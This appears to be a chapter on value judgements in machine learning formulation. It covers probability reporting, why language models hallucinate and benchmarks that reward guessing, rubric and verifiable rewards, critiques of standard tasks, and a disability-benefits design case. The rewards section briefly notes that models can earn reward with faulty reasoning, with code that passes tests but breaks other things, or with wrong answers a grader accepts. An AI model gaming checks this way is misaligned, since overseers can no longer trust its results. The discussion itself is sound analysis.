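Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the seriousness of a mistake determines how much evidence is enough, but concluded that scientists should report a hypothesis's probability and let other people decide what to do. He argued that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, so a scientist cannot accept or reject it in a way that suits them all.

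Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the chance of contamination is 1%. Suppose also that using a bad batch is 999 times as bad as wasting a good one for the child, and 19 times as bad for the monkey. By the threshold formula, the doctor should reject the batch if the chance of contamination is above 0.1% and the vet should reject it if the chance is above 5%, so at 1% only the doctor should reject it. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them, but the 1% figure is useful to both.

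Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his proposal didn't resemble ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

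Jeffrey's proposal is more practical in machine learning, where a classifier can give a probability for every case. The same model can then serve one clinic that uses a threshold of 0.1 and another that uses 0.5. Karaca argues that machine learning conflicts with Jeffrey's position, because modellers build the costs of errors into training and different costs produce different models. This is true of the bank's model, which only accepts or rejects. But classifiers can also be probabilistic, as Karaca notes, and a bank using one could leave the costs out of training and use them only to set the threshold.

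A stronger objection is that a limited model has to be wrong somewhere, and the loss affects where. Suppose three equally common kinds of patient have risks of 2%, 14% and 60%, and a model can separate only two groups. It could merge the first two kinds and report risks of 8% and 60%, or merge the last two and report 2% and 37%. Both versions are calibrated, meaning the reported risk for each group matches the share of its members who are ill.

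Cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, is lower on average for the first version (0.41 against 0.47). If that version is chosen, a clinic with a threshold of 0.1 will send home patients whose true risk is 14%, whom it would have called back under the second. A clinic with a threshold of 0.5 does better with the first version, because under the second it would send home patients whose true risk is 60%. Choosing cross-entropy therefore benefits the clinic with the higher threshold before anyone has set a threshold. A model that could separate all three groups would serve both clinics, so this objection weakens as models and datasets improve.

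Other choices affect a probability no matter how flexible the model is. Biddle's *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020) examines value judgements in the design of software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. If such software learns from arrests, it estimates the probability of arrest, and calibration won't turn that into the probability of crime. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* criticises the general strategy of confining values to the data and to the decisions people make with the output, because that strategy leaves out value-laden choices in the design itself.

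Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, is more cautious. He thinks some philosophers conclude too quickly that social values must fill the gap when data don't single out one model, because designers often have purely epistemic reasons for their choices. He accepts, however, that other values come in when designers put those reasons into practice. The three kinds of patient fit this view well. Cross-entropy has a good epistemic justification because the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, and the conflict between the clinics appears only because the model cannot represent those probabilities.

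The form of a report matters too. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but argues that scientists who advise governments must still make value judgements for practical reasons, some of which concern the form in which they have to communicate their results. Similarly, when a risk tool reports "low", "medium" or "high" because its users don't want a number, whoever sets the boundaries between those categories has to consider how people will act on them.

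### What next-token training treats as correct

Developers first train a language model on a large collection of text. At each position in a document, the loss is

−log P(next token | the text so far)

for the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. This is cross-entropy with the document as the label, so the correct answer is whatever the writer wrote.

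If 100 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and 70 continue with "Canberra" and 30 with "Sydney", the average loss is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%. A model that gave Canberra 100% would have an infinite loss, even though Canberra is the capital.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models would make things up after this stage of training even if every document were true. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing, a method Alan Turing devised. If 20% appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

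A more general result compares producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone uses a language model to sort statements into true and false by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. Half of the statements are true, and half are random falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is 2/364, because the correct date and "I don't know" are both acceptable and the other 364 dates are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 40% of statements about birthdays, at least 79% of its own answers will be wrong. δ matters because next-token training tends to make it small.

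Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that errors are inevitable in a finished product. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would have a high next-token loss because it would be very bad at predicting text.

### Why tests reward guessing

After this first stage, developers train the model further to make it more useful and honest, and they compare versions on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than declining to answer whenever there is any chance of being right.

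Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

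Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of k, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) > k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty k is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) This is the same formula as the clinic's, with a wrong answer as the false alarm (loss k) and a missed point as the miss (loss 1). With a penalty of 1, the model that declined still has 60 points, and the one that guessed falls to 28.

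School exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, which earlier research on language models had mostly left out. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer may do best under one penalty and a model that guesses more may do best under another. If it is stated, one model can adapt its answers and do best under every penalty. They also want the main benchmarks to make this change, because developers can ignore a separate honesty test if guessing still improves their scores on the main ones.

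Someone still has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error would do, but that this harm varies too much between problems, applications and users for such a penalty to be practical. They settle for thresholds that are openly stated, even if somewhat arbitrary. Stating the threshold makes grading consistent, but it doesn't show that 0.5 suits questions about drug doses, or that 0.9 suits someone trying to remember a film's title.

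Their three-way scoring treats all wrong answers alike, so a date that is off by one day scores the same as one that is off by fifty years. It also ignores many useful ways to express doubt, such as asking a question or leaving out an uncertain detail. They explain why models keep guessing by pointing to incentives, but they don't test whether changing the benchmarks would lead developers to build models that guess less.

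### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with an index that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore equals the reward for a right one, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

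According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the firm introduced the test in November 2025, and the best scored 13. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 43.

The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't make a model good. On the leaderboard that GPT-6 Astra tops, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. A model can also have both a high rate and a high index score. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, and its index score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%, which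 makes its hallucination rate nearly three quarters.

Whether that is too much guessing depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. An imaginary, more cautious model might get 50% right and 5% wrong and decline the rest. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 67 and the cautious model scores 50. With the firm's penalty of 1, the cautious model scores 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 43. With a penalty of 9, the cautious model scores 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores −149, assuming that neither changes its answers.

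Performance on other tests is a poor guide to this kind of reliability. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the firm's general index of ability but badly on this test because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, which is less capable in general, did well on it. Three of the ten tests then in the general index also appear in Kalai and colleagues' list of benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the models also differed in size and training.

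### Rewards that a program can check

Right-or-wrong scoring can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for example by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The reward is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable.

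In one common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so training pushes the model towards each success and, more weakly, away from each failure. People don't have to write example solutions, as they would for next-token training, or compare pairs of answers, as they would for a reward learned from preferences. The model can also find methods that don't appear in its training texts.

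Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, spells out the word and reliably gets the right answer, 1. Reinforcement learning may explain the improvement, but the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Letter counting does suit reinforcement learning, because the answer is easy to check and working step by step makes success more likely.

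When a program computes the reward, the reward covers only what the program checks. If it compares final answers, a faulty argument that ends in the right answer gets the full reward. If it runs tests on code, the code can pass them and still break something that no test covers. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, counts a repair as correct if it passes such tests. IFEval uses programs to check whether a model has followed instructions. Such a program can confirm that an answer has fewer than 200 words, but not that the answer is useful.

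A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also never favours "I don't know" over a guess. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing applies to any grader that gives no credit for "I don't know", including a program that supplies rewards during training. Their paper also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about rewards from a checking program, because GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied largely on human preferences.

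Developers can change the reward as well as the test. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is about training language models to reason about their own uncertainty. One reward with this aim has the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and pays

c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p. With a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims certainty can expect −0.4, and one that states 30% can expect 0.09. The model still does better to offer its best guess than to say nothing and get 0, but it now has a reason to attach an honest probability to it. This is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey proposed, since each user can decide how much confidence is enough.

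### Written rubrics

No program can check whether a summary of a disability claim is good. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model grade the summary against it. The benefits office's rubric might include "mentions whether the applicant can wash without help" and "contains no statement that the file doesn't support".

Rubrics make it possible to score many more tasks, but the scores depend on the grader. Haldar and Hockenmaier got inconsistent scores from model judges, which would become inconsistent rewards in training. Kalai and colleagues also warn that language models sometimes accept confident wrong answers as correct, even when grading mathematics. A model trained on such grades could learn to write wrong answers that the grader accepts.

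A rubric doesn't automatically remove the incentive to guess either. WildBench was the only one of the ten benchmarks that didn't grade answers simply as right or wrong. Instead, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric. Kalai and colleagues note that under this rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer containing invented facts.

The points in a rubric work like any other penalties. Suppose the office's rubric gives one point for each relevant fact in a summary and subtracts k points for each false statement. A doubtful statement is then worth including when its chance of being true exceeds k/(k + 1). If k is 0, the summary should include every statement that might be true. If k is 9, it should include only statements that are at least 90% likely to be true, and it will leave out some real symptoms. A false statement that an applicant lives with her daughter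 could make her lose the benefit, whereas a missing fact may take a reviewer only ten minutes to find in the file, so k should be well above 1. If reviewers never open the files, an omission could also make her lose the benefit, and the same k would be too high.

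## Reusing a shared formulation or writing a new one

Most teams fit their problem to a standard task, with its existing methods, datasets and scoring rules, rather than choosing a task type, an output format and a loss from scratch. This saves a lot of work, but the team also takes on choices that someone else made for a different purpose.

### What a team gains from a standard task

Named entity recognition is a form of sequence labelling in which a program marks the names of things and gives each a type. Researchers long used it to find people and places in articles. Newman-Griffis cites its spread to materials science as an example of why shared formulations are useful, since a team that recognises a new labelling problem as an old one can use existing methods.

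The materials scientists in that example, Trewartha, Walker and colleagues, wanted to turn research papers into a searchable database (*Quantifying the advantage of domain-specific pre-training on named entity recognition tasks*, 2022). They kept the task of named entity recognition but replaced people and places with materials, properties and synthesis methods. In "hydrothermal synthesis of titanium dioxide", for example, the first two words are tagged as the beginning and end of a synthesis method, "of" as outside any entity, and the last two words as the beginning and end of a material. The tagging scheme, the model designs and much of the software already existed.

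They also reused language models. BERT had been trained on books and Wikipedia, and SciBERT on scientific papers. The team trained a third model, MatBERT, on 50 million paragraphs of materials science, which took eight graphics processors about a month. Such models already contain a lot of information about language, so they need few labelled examples. The three datasets had 800 abstracts on solid-state materials, 455 on doping (adding small amounts of another substance to a material) and 85 paragraphs on gold nanoparticles.

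The three models had the same design, so differences in their results came from their training text. MatBERT's F1 scores were 1–4% higher than SciBERT's, which were 3–9% higher than BERT's. Trewartha and colleagues released MatBERT and their code, so other teams can skip the month of training.

The new labels still left out information that chemists might need. The doping annotators marked only sentences with direct information about doping, and skipped one reporting that a layer of titanium dioxide had not taken up the added substance. A chemist planning an experiment might want to know about such failures. The properties of gold nanoparticles depend heavily on size and shape, but the labels covered only shape and general description, because the texts contained too few dimensions for a model to learn from. Trewartha and colleagues add that models tend to perform better with fewer labels,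 which is a reason to drop a label even if chemists need it.

A more basic limit is that the borrowed task finds names but does not connect them. Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, describe a database built by running MatBERT on about five million papers and linking any two entities that appeared in the same paper. If a paper reports that one material conducts electricity well and another does not, the database links both to conductivity. Chemists also want the actual relations, which are harder to extract than names. In a study of polymer solar cells, the F-1 score was 0.69 for pairs of linked facts, 0.58 for triples and 0.43 for complete four-part records.

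### Towards one format for everything

Researchers have also tried to fit many tasks into a single format. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recasts ten language tasks, including translation and summarisation, as question answering. For instance, the system classifies a film review by answering a question about its sentiment.

Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, object to treating question answering as a task, because questions such as "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" have little in common beyond being questions. They propose testing whether each question could be replaced with a number. If every review comes with "What's the sentiment?", the number 1 would work just as well, and the task is classification. But if the questions combine many ideas in new ways, replacing them with numbers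 would remove part of the problem.

Gardner and colleagues accepted three reasons for using the format. People may really be asking questions, ordinary language may be easier for annotators than a technical scheme, or a model trained on one set of questions may help with a closely related task. They doubted that putting every task into one format would help more generally, because one model trained on all ten decathlon tasks did worse on most of them than separate models did. Their doubt is less convincing now that one large model can do all ten, but the number test is still useful.

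*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) went further with T5, a model that handles every task by reading some text and writing some text. A short prefix, such as "translate English to German:", indicates the task. Since the model, loss and training procedure stay the same, researchers can change one thing at a time and measure its effect on dozens of tasks. For example, without initial training on web text, the basic version's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, fell from 83.3 to 66.2.

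Some tasks had to change to fit the shared text format. One task was to predict a similarity score between 1 and 5. Raffel and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and wrote them as text, giving 21 possible answers. If the correct score is 2.6, a loss designed for numbers penalises 2.8 much less than 5.0, but a loss on text has no built-in measure of which number is closer.

Another task asked whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun. In the new format, the model had to write the correct noun. Examples labelled "false" rule out one noun without giving the right one, so they could not be used for training, and roughly half of that training set was lost. The output format therefore determined which human judgements were used to train the model.

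*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists 26 cases from 2015 to 2021 in which researchers first moved a language task from one format to another, 16 of them in the final two years. They recast named entity recognition alone as classifying every possible span, answering questions, writing out a list of names, and filling in blanks. Huang, He and colleagues (2024) brought the question format to materials science in *Application of machine reading comprehension techniques for named entity recognition*.

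These versions are not quite equivalent. A program that classifies each span separately can mark both "Bank of China" and "China", so someone has to decide whether names may overlap. The question version needs wording such as "Find organizations in the text, including companies, agencies and institutions", so people can read and dispute its definition of an organization.

### What prompting removes and what it hides

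Many teams now describe the task in a prompt to a general model instead of using a separate one. Sundaram and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the schema, the list of things and relations to extract. The schema is part of the training labels for a model like MatBERT, so adding a category usually means labelling more text and retraining, whereas with a large language model it means editing the prompt.

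Prompting therefore removes the need to settle the categories early and reduces much of the temptation to ask only questions that existing labels can answer. The benefits office could add "needs help washing" to its list in an afternoon. Accuracy was an obstacle at first. *Ontology-conformal recognition of materials entities using language models* found only moderate performance from prompts with ten examples of each entity type. But Sundaram and colleagues report that the best recent systems typically reach precision and recall between the high 80s and mid 90s per cent on materials tasks.

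The remaining choices are easier to overlook. A materials scientist who asks a model for a metal's "strength" could mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength. If the prompt doesn't specify one, the answer depends on the model's training and the text it is given. An instruction to return "null" when a paper reports no value acts as a "none of these" option, and leaving it out makes the model more likely to supply a number anyway.

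Someone also has to decide which label each of the model's words stands for. Suppose a model completes "I expected worse. The film was ___" with "fine" 40% of the time, "terrible" 15% and "great" 10%. The review is labeled negative if only "great" counts as positive and only "terrible" as negative, but positive if "fine" also counts as positive. Sun and colleagues call this mapping from words to labels a verbalizer, and note that its design strongly affects performance.

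Raffel and colleagues found that the wording of T5's prefixes made little difference, whereas Sundaram and colleagues stress how much prompts matter. The prefixes probably mattered little because T5 learned each task from thousands of labelled examples, which defined the task regardless of the prefix. When a team relies on a prompt alone, the wording has to define the task.

Other choices come from the model's earlier training, where the person writing the prompt cannot see them. Sundaram and colleagues describe a study in which models tended to attach a property to the first material in a sentence, even when the property belonged to another material. Further training on examples with the order shuffled reduced this error.

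The text used for initial training also reflects choices. To clean T5's web text, Raffel and colleagues deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), that list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. It includes "sex", so the filter would delete a page of legal advice on sex discrimination along with pornography. Someone who later used the model to sort discrimination complaints would have no reason to suspect from the prompt that such pages had been filtered out.

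The benefits office could ask a general model whether each applicant has a "severe" disability and get 1,000 answers without anyone defining the word. Training its own classifier would at least have required staff to collect past decisions and notice where they conflicted. The office can recover some of that scrutiny by putting its official standard in the prompt and trying several reasonable wordings. If two wordings give different answers for 8% of files, 80 applicants' results depend on a choice of wording that nobody has made deliberately.

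### Criticisms of abstraction

A standard task is an abstraction that keeps some details of a situation and drops others. Phil Agre, who trained as an AI researcher, wrote an influential criticism of how his field abstracted situations, *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997). He argued that AI's technical terms have two meanings at once. "Planning" is both an everyday word for something people do and the name of a formal method for finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The everyday meaning is so broad that researchers could describe almost any activity as planning, which made it hard to notice what the formal method left out.

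Agre was interested in routine activities such as making breakfast, in which people mostly respond to what is in front of them. He found that the field's vocabulary made alternatives to planning hard even to state. Later task names also blur technical and everyday meanings. A program that selects a phrase from a passage performs "reading comprehension" in the technical sense, but people can easily assume that it does so in the everyday sense too. Agre wanted researchers to keep building systems while questioning the assumptions in their methods.

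Selbst, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps for people who try to build fair systems. The benefits office could fall into any of them:

- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the result. The office might check that its classifier treats men and women equally but ignore how often staff overrule it for each.
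- The portability trap is moving a tool to a social setting it doesn't suit, such as using a classifier built for cash benefits to assign home care.
- The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a contested idea like fairness. Equal error rates would not satisfy an applicant who never had a chance to explain her case.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Doctors might start writing notes in the phrases that the software picks up.
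- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical, when the office might do better to hire more reviewers.

Reuse can also fail for purely technical reasons. Sundaram and colleagues report that precision fell from 90% to 66% when researchers applied extraction rules tuned on papers about organic materials to inorganic chemistry and physics. A small test on local data can reveal that sort of failure, but not that home care and cash benefits call for different ideas of need.

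*The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) develops the point about formalism using a well-known definition of fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly and expresses similarity as a mathematical measure. But the definition doesn't specify which features make people similar. If two applicants have the same diagnosis and only one lives alone, people who disagree about whether to treat the applicants alike can both accept the definition.

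Green and Hu also discuss COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When sentencing, judges have to balance preventing further crimes, deterring other people, rehabilitating the defendant and punishing justly. Only the first aim has a measure that suits machine learning, so giving judges a risk score might lead them to put more weight on preventing further crimes. That would change sentencing policy without public debate. Green and Hu present this as a danger and do not measure whether judges' priorities shifted.

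*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what the field rewards by coding the values expressed in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalisation in 89%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The last figure does not show that the researchers were careless, because there may be little to say about harm in a paper on a training method. But a team that takes a task from this literature should expect that the people who designed it valued high scores and wide use more than fit with any particular setting.

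Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise tests that claim to measure general ability. Their title, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, alludes to a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum's last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that collections such as GLUE and the image dataset ImageNet likewise contain only what their makers gathered and can't represent language or vision as a whole. Today's models succeed at such varied work that it is reasonable to call them general, but the benefits office still can't tell from an average over many tests how well a model reads its files.

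Researchers don't always agree on what the standard tasks are, either. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners about eight language tasks, including question answering. They found that people generally had not defined the tasks clearly and consistently. They separate disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure success at it. For example, people might differ over whether "Washington" in "Washington declined to comment" names a place or a government. Even if they agree that it names a government, they might differ over how much credit a program deserves for marking only part of a longer name. Better scoring rules could help with only the second kind of disagreement.

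*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) separates good abstractions from bad ones by whether they are grounded. An abstraction is grounded if people deliberately choose which details to keep, with the context in mind. It is ungrounded if it removes details so important that it fails at its stated goal or disproportionately disadvantages some people. The paper's example is a university exercise in predicting insurance risk from medical records. The instructions told students to delete unusual patients as "noise", and the three researchers realised that they themselves belonged to the groups they were deleting.

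Suppose 970 patients cost an insurer $1,000 each and 30 cost $50,000 each. The average is $2,470, but it falls to $1,000 if an analyst removes the 30. Predictions for the remaining patients would look excellent, but the insurer would budget for less than half of its costs. Deleting a record that lists a patient's age as 430 would be different, because that record is a mistake. Raman and colleagues draw on their own experience and can't show how common such exercises are, but the distinction they make between mistaken records and real extreme values holds either way.

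Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues argue in *Rigor in AI* (2025) that AI researchers usually think of rigour as applying methods correctly. They would extend it to the background knowledge, norms and concepts that come before the methods, and to the reporting and interpretation that come after. For example, the makers of software that predicts criminality from photographs of faces could apply the statistics correctly and still rely on the baseless assumption that people's looks reveal their character.

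A less obvious example is using AI to simulate the people who take part in user research. This suits a field that values efficiency and scale, but it may conflict with the reasons for consulting people, such as giving them a say. More accurate simulations would not remove that conflict. Olteanu and colleagues require researchers to state and justify their assumptions, but not to adopt any particular ones.

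### The case for standard tasks

A defender of standard tasks can point out that custom tasks leave things out too. A new formulation for the benefits office might leave out more, since a few people would write it in a hurry. Raman and colleagues themselves call abstraction useful and necessary.

The assumptions behind standard tasks are also public. Anyone can read the annotation rules, download the data and look for mistakes, and much of the criticism depends on this. People can object to the word list behind T5 because Raffel and colleagues disclosed it. Keyes could show how researchers understood gender because those researchers had published dozens of papers on the same task. A private formulation may avoid criticism simply because outsiders cannot see it. CarCorp's decision to divide borrowers at a credit score of 500 became public only because a researcher was working there.

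New formulations are also expensive, and their results are hard to compare. Sundaram and colleagues note that materials science lacks broad standard tests, so most teams have experts label a small test set of their own. A system that scores 90% on one team's test may be worse than a system that scores 85% on another's. Small test sets also give imprecise estimates. If a system gets 85 of 100 random cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 78% to 92%. With the same score on 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 83% to 87%. Many teams can share the cost of labelling 1,000 cases for a standard task, but a team with its own task has to pay for all of them.

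These are good reasons not to prefer custom formulations in general, but they are weaker answers to a specific complaint about a specific task. Publishing an assumption exposes it to criticism but doesn't ensure that anyone will criticize it. Papers on automatic gender recognition, for example, openly used two categories for two decades. A mistake in a popular task also spreads to every system built on it, whereas separate teams would probably make different mistakes. Comparable scores are helpful only if the task measures something the users need.

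A new formulation seems to have been worth the effort for alloys. Two alloys can have the same composition but different properties because they were processed differently, so a database organised by composition can conflate them. Sundaram and colleagues describe LitXBench, a project that identifies each material by how it was made and links its composition and measurements to that process. Its F-1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a system organised by composition. The systems may have differed in other ways, so the schema may not explain the whole gap. Other teams can also use the project's test set of 1,426 measurements from 19 papers, which shows how a new formulation can become a shared one if it is published.

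### When to reuse, adapt or replace

A team can start with pairs of cases that its users need to treat differently, and check whether the standard task allows different outputs for them. For example, a task that records only composition can't distinguish two alloys that have the same composition but different heat treatments. Named entity recognition is enough for a chemist who only wants to find papers that mention titanium dioxide, because it can separate those papers from the rest.

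The next step is to label perhaps 100 real cases by hand, with an option for "doesn't fit" and space for a reason. If nearly everything fits, the team can reuse the task as it is. If the cases that don't fit show that a category is missing, the team can adapt the task by changing the labels, as Trewartha and colleagues did. But if annotators keep wanting to record which measurement belongs to which material, new labels won't be enough, and the team needs a task that includes relations. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of cases, so the team should also look for people whom the categories are likely to fit badly.

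A borrowed model or set of rules may not work on new material even if it is a good fit, as the fall from 90% to 66% showed. The team can use the same hand-labelled cases as a first check. For a prompt, it can also use the number test from Gardner and colleagues. If the team could replace its question with a number, it is asking the same thing about every case, and it should write down exactly what each possible answer means.

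A new formulation deserves more effort when mistakes seriously harm people who had no part in choosing the task. A mistake by the benefits office can take away an applicant's income, so the office has more reason to pay for new labels than a chemist who loses a minute on an irrelevant paper.

A team that writes its own task should keep its results comparable with those from the standard task where it can. If the benefits office records five levels of severity, it can still merge them into two and compare its results with those of offices that use two.

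Sometimes the right decision is to build nothing. No choice of labels or format would make it possible to read criminality from a face, and a ready-made dataset for the purpose only makes it easier for a team to make the mistake of trying.

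## Comparing formulations before building: a worked case

A team can compare formulations on paper before it trains anything, which is much easier than fixing a bad choice after launch. The steps below are for a team starting a project, but a reviewer can also apply them to a finished system.

1. Write down the decision, who makes it now, and what happens to a person after each possible output.
2. Write at least two plausible definitions of whatever the decision depends on, such as need or disability.
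3. For each definition, work out the task, output and training signal, and the data they require.
4. Go through some real cases by hand, noting what each version would report and what it could not.
5. Build rough versions and count the people whose results depend on which version the team uses.
6. Compare the best version with building nothing, then record the choice and what would reopen it.

Disability benefits are a good test of this procedure because people disagree about what disability is.

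### Three definitions of disability

Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, imagine AI tools for two decisions: which problems a disabled patient and her healthcare providers should deal with first, and whether an applicant qualifies for a government benefit. They did not build or test any of the tools, and they invented the people in their example, who have spinal cord injuries and use mobility aids such as wheelchairs.

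They design each tool three times, using three definitions:

- In the medical model, disability is an attribute of a person that usually comes from a health condition or injury, and a doctor can diagnose it.
- In the social model, disability arises between a person and her surroundings. A wheelchair user has a disability in a building with stairs but may have none in a building with a lift.
- In the relational model, disability also depends on relationships, support and political power, and disabled people share a political identity.

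These definitions pick out different people. Suppose Hugo has a diagnosis of chronic pain, but medication and good support let him do almost everything he wants. Ines has severe arthritis and struggles in any job that involves moving around, but she has no diagnosis that meets the official criteria. The medical model counts Hugo as disabled and leaves out Ines, while the social model does roughly the reverse. More accurate records about them would not settle which model to use.

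Newman-Griffis and colleagues specify four elements for each version of a tool. The scope is what the tool analyses and where people will use it. The data are the records it draws on. The use is the tool's role in the decision. The operational definition is the procedure that turns the data into an output.

For the care decision, the medical version searches medical records and data from wearable devices and home sensors for severe or persistent conditions, to guide treatment. The social version uses the patient's own reports, images of her surroundings and reports on local infrastructure to identify barriers, to guide decisions about assistive devices and better access. The relational version searches health and social services records for unmet needs, so that staff can connect her with the right services. A patient could reasonably want all three, since one care plan can include physiotherapy,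 a ramp and a home aide. The three are harder to combine in the benefits decision, which must be yes or no.

### One applicant under each definition

In the benefits case, the tool finds relevant evidence in an applicant's records and shows it to an assessor, with links to the source. Newman-Griffis and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility. They would rather the tool find too much evidence than too little, because an assessor can dismiss an irrelevant passage more easily than notice a missing one. They leave the choice of algorithm open, so the table supplies a task, output and training signal that would suit each definition.

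| Definition | Task | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Mark passages about impairments and match them to the official criteria | For each criterion: met, not met or too little evidence | Medical assessors' matches between passages and criteria |
| Social | Find activities that the applicant has trouble with and link each one to a barrier | A list of activities and barriers | Labels from occupational therapists and disabled people |
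| Relational | Compare the applicant's needs with the support she has | For each need: met, unmet or unknown | Social workers' and applicants' judgements of whether support is sufficient |

Suppose Grace, who has a spinal cord injury and uses a wheelchair, applies for the benefit. She works in an office with a lift, but her flat is up a flight of stairs. Her sister helps her down every morning and drives her to work. The sister is moving away next month, and the local home-care service has put Grace on a waiting list.

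The medical version would show that Grace's injury meets the criterion for loss of leg function. Its labels cover only impairments, so it could not show the stairs or her sister, however clearly Grace's file described them. The social version would show that Grace can't leave home without help because of the stairs, but it could not show whether her injury meets the official criteria or that she is on a waiting list.

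The relational version would show that her need for home care is unmet and her need for transport is met. It could not show how severe her injury is. Unless someone added dates to the output, it also could not show that she will lose her transport next month.

All three reports are accurate, but they point to different responses. The medical report suggests paying the benefit, the social report suggests installing a stairlift, and the relational report suggests speeding up home care.

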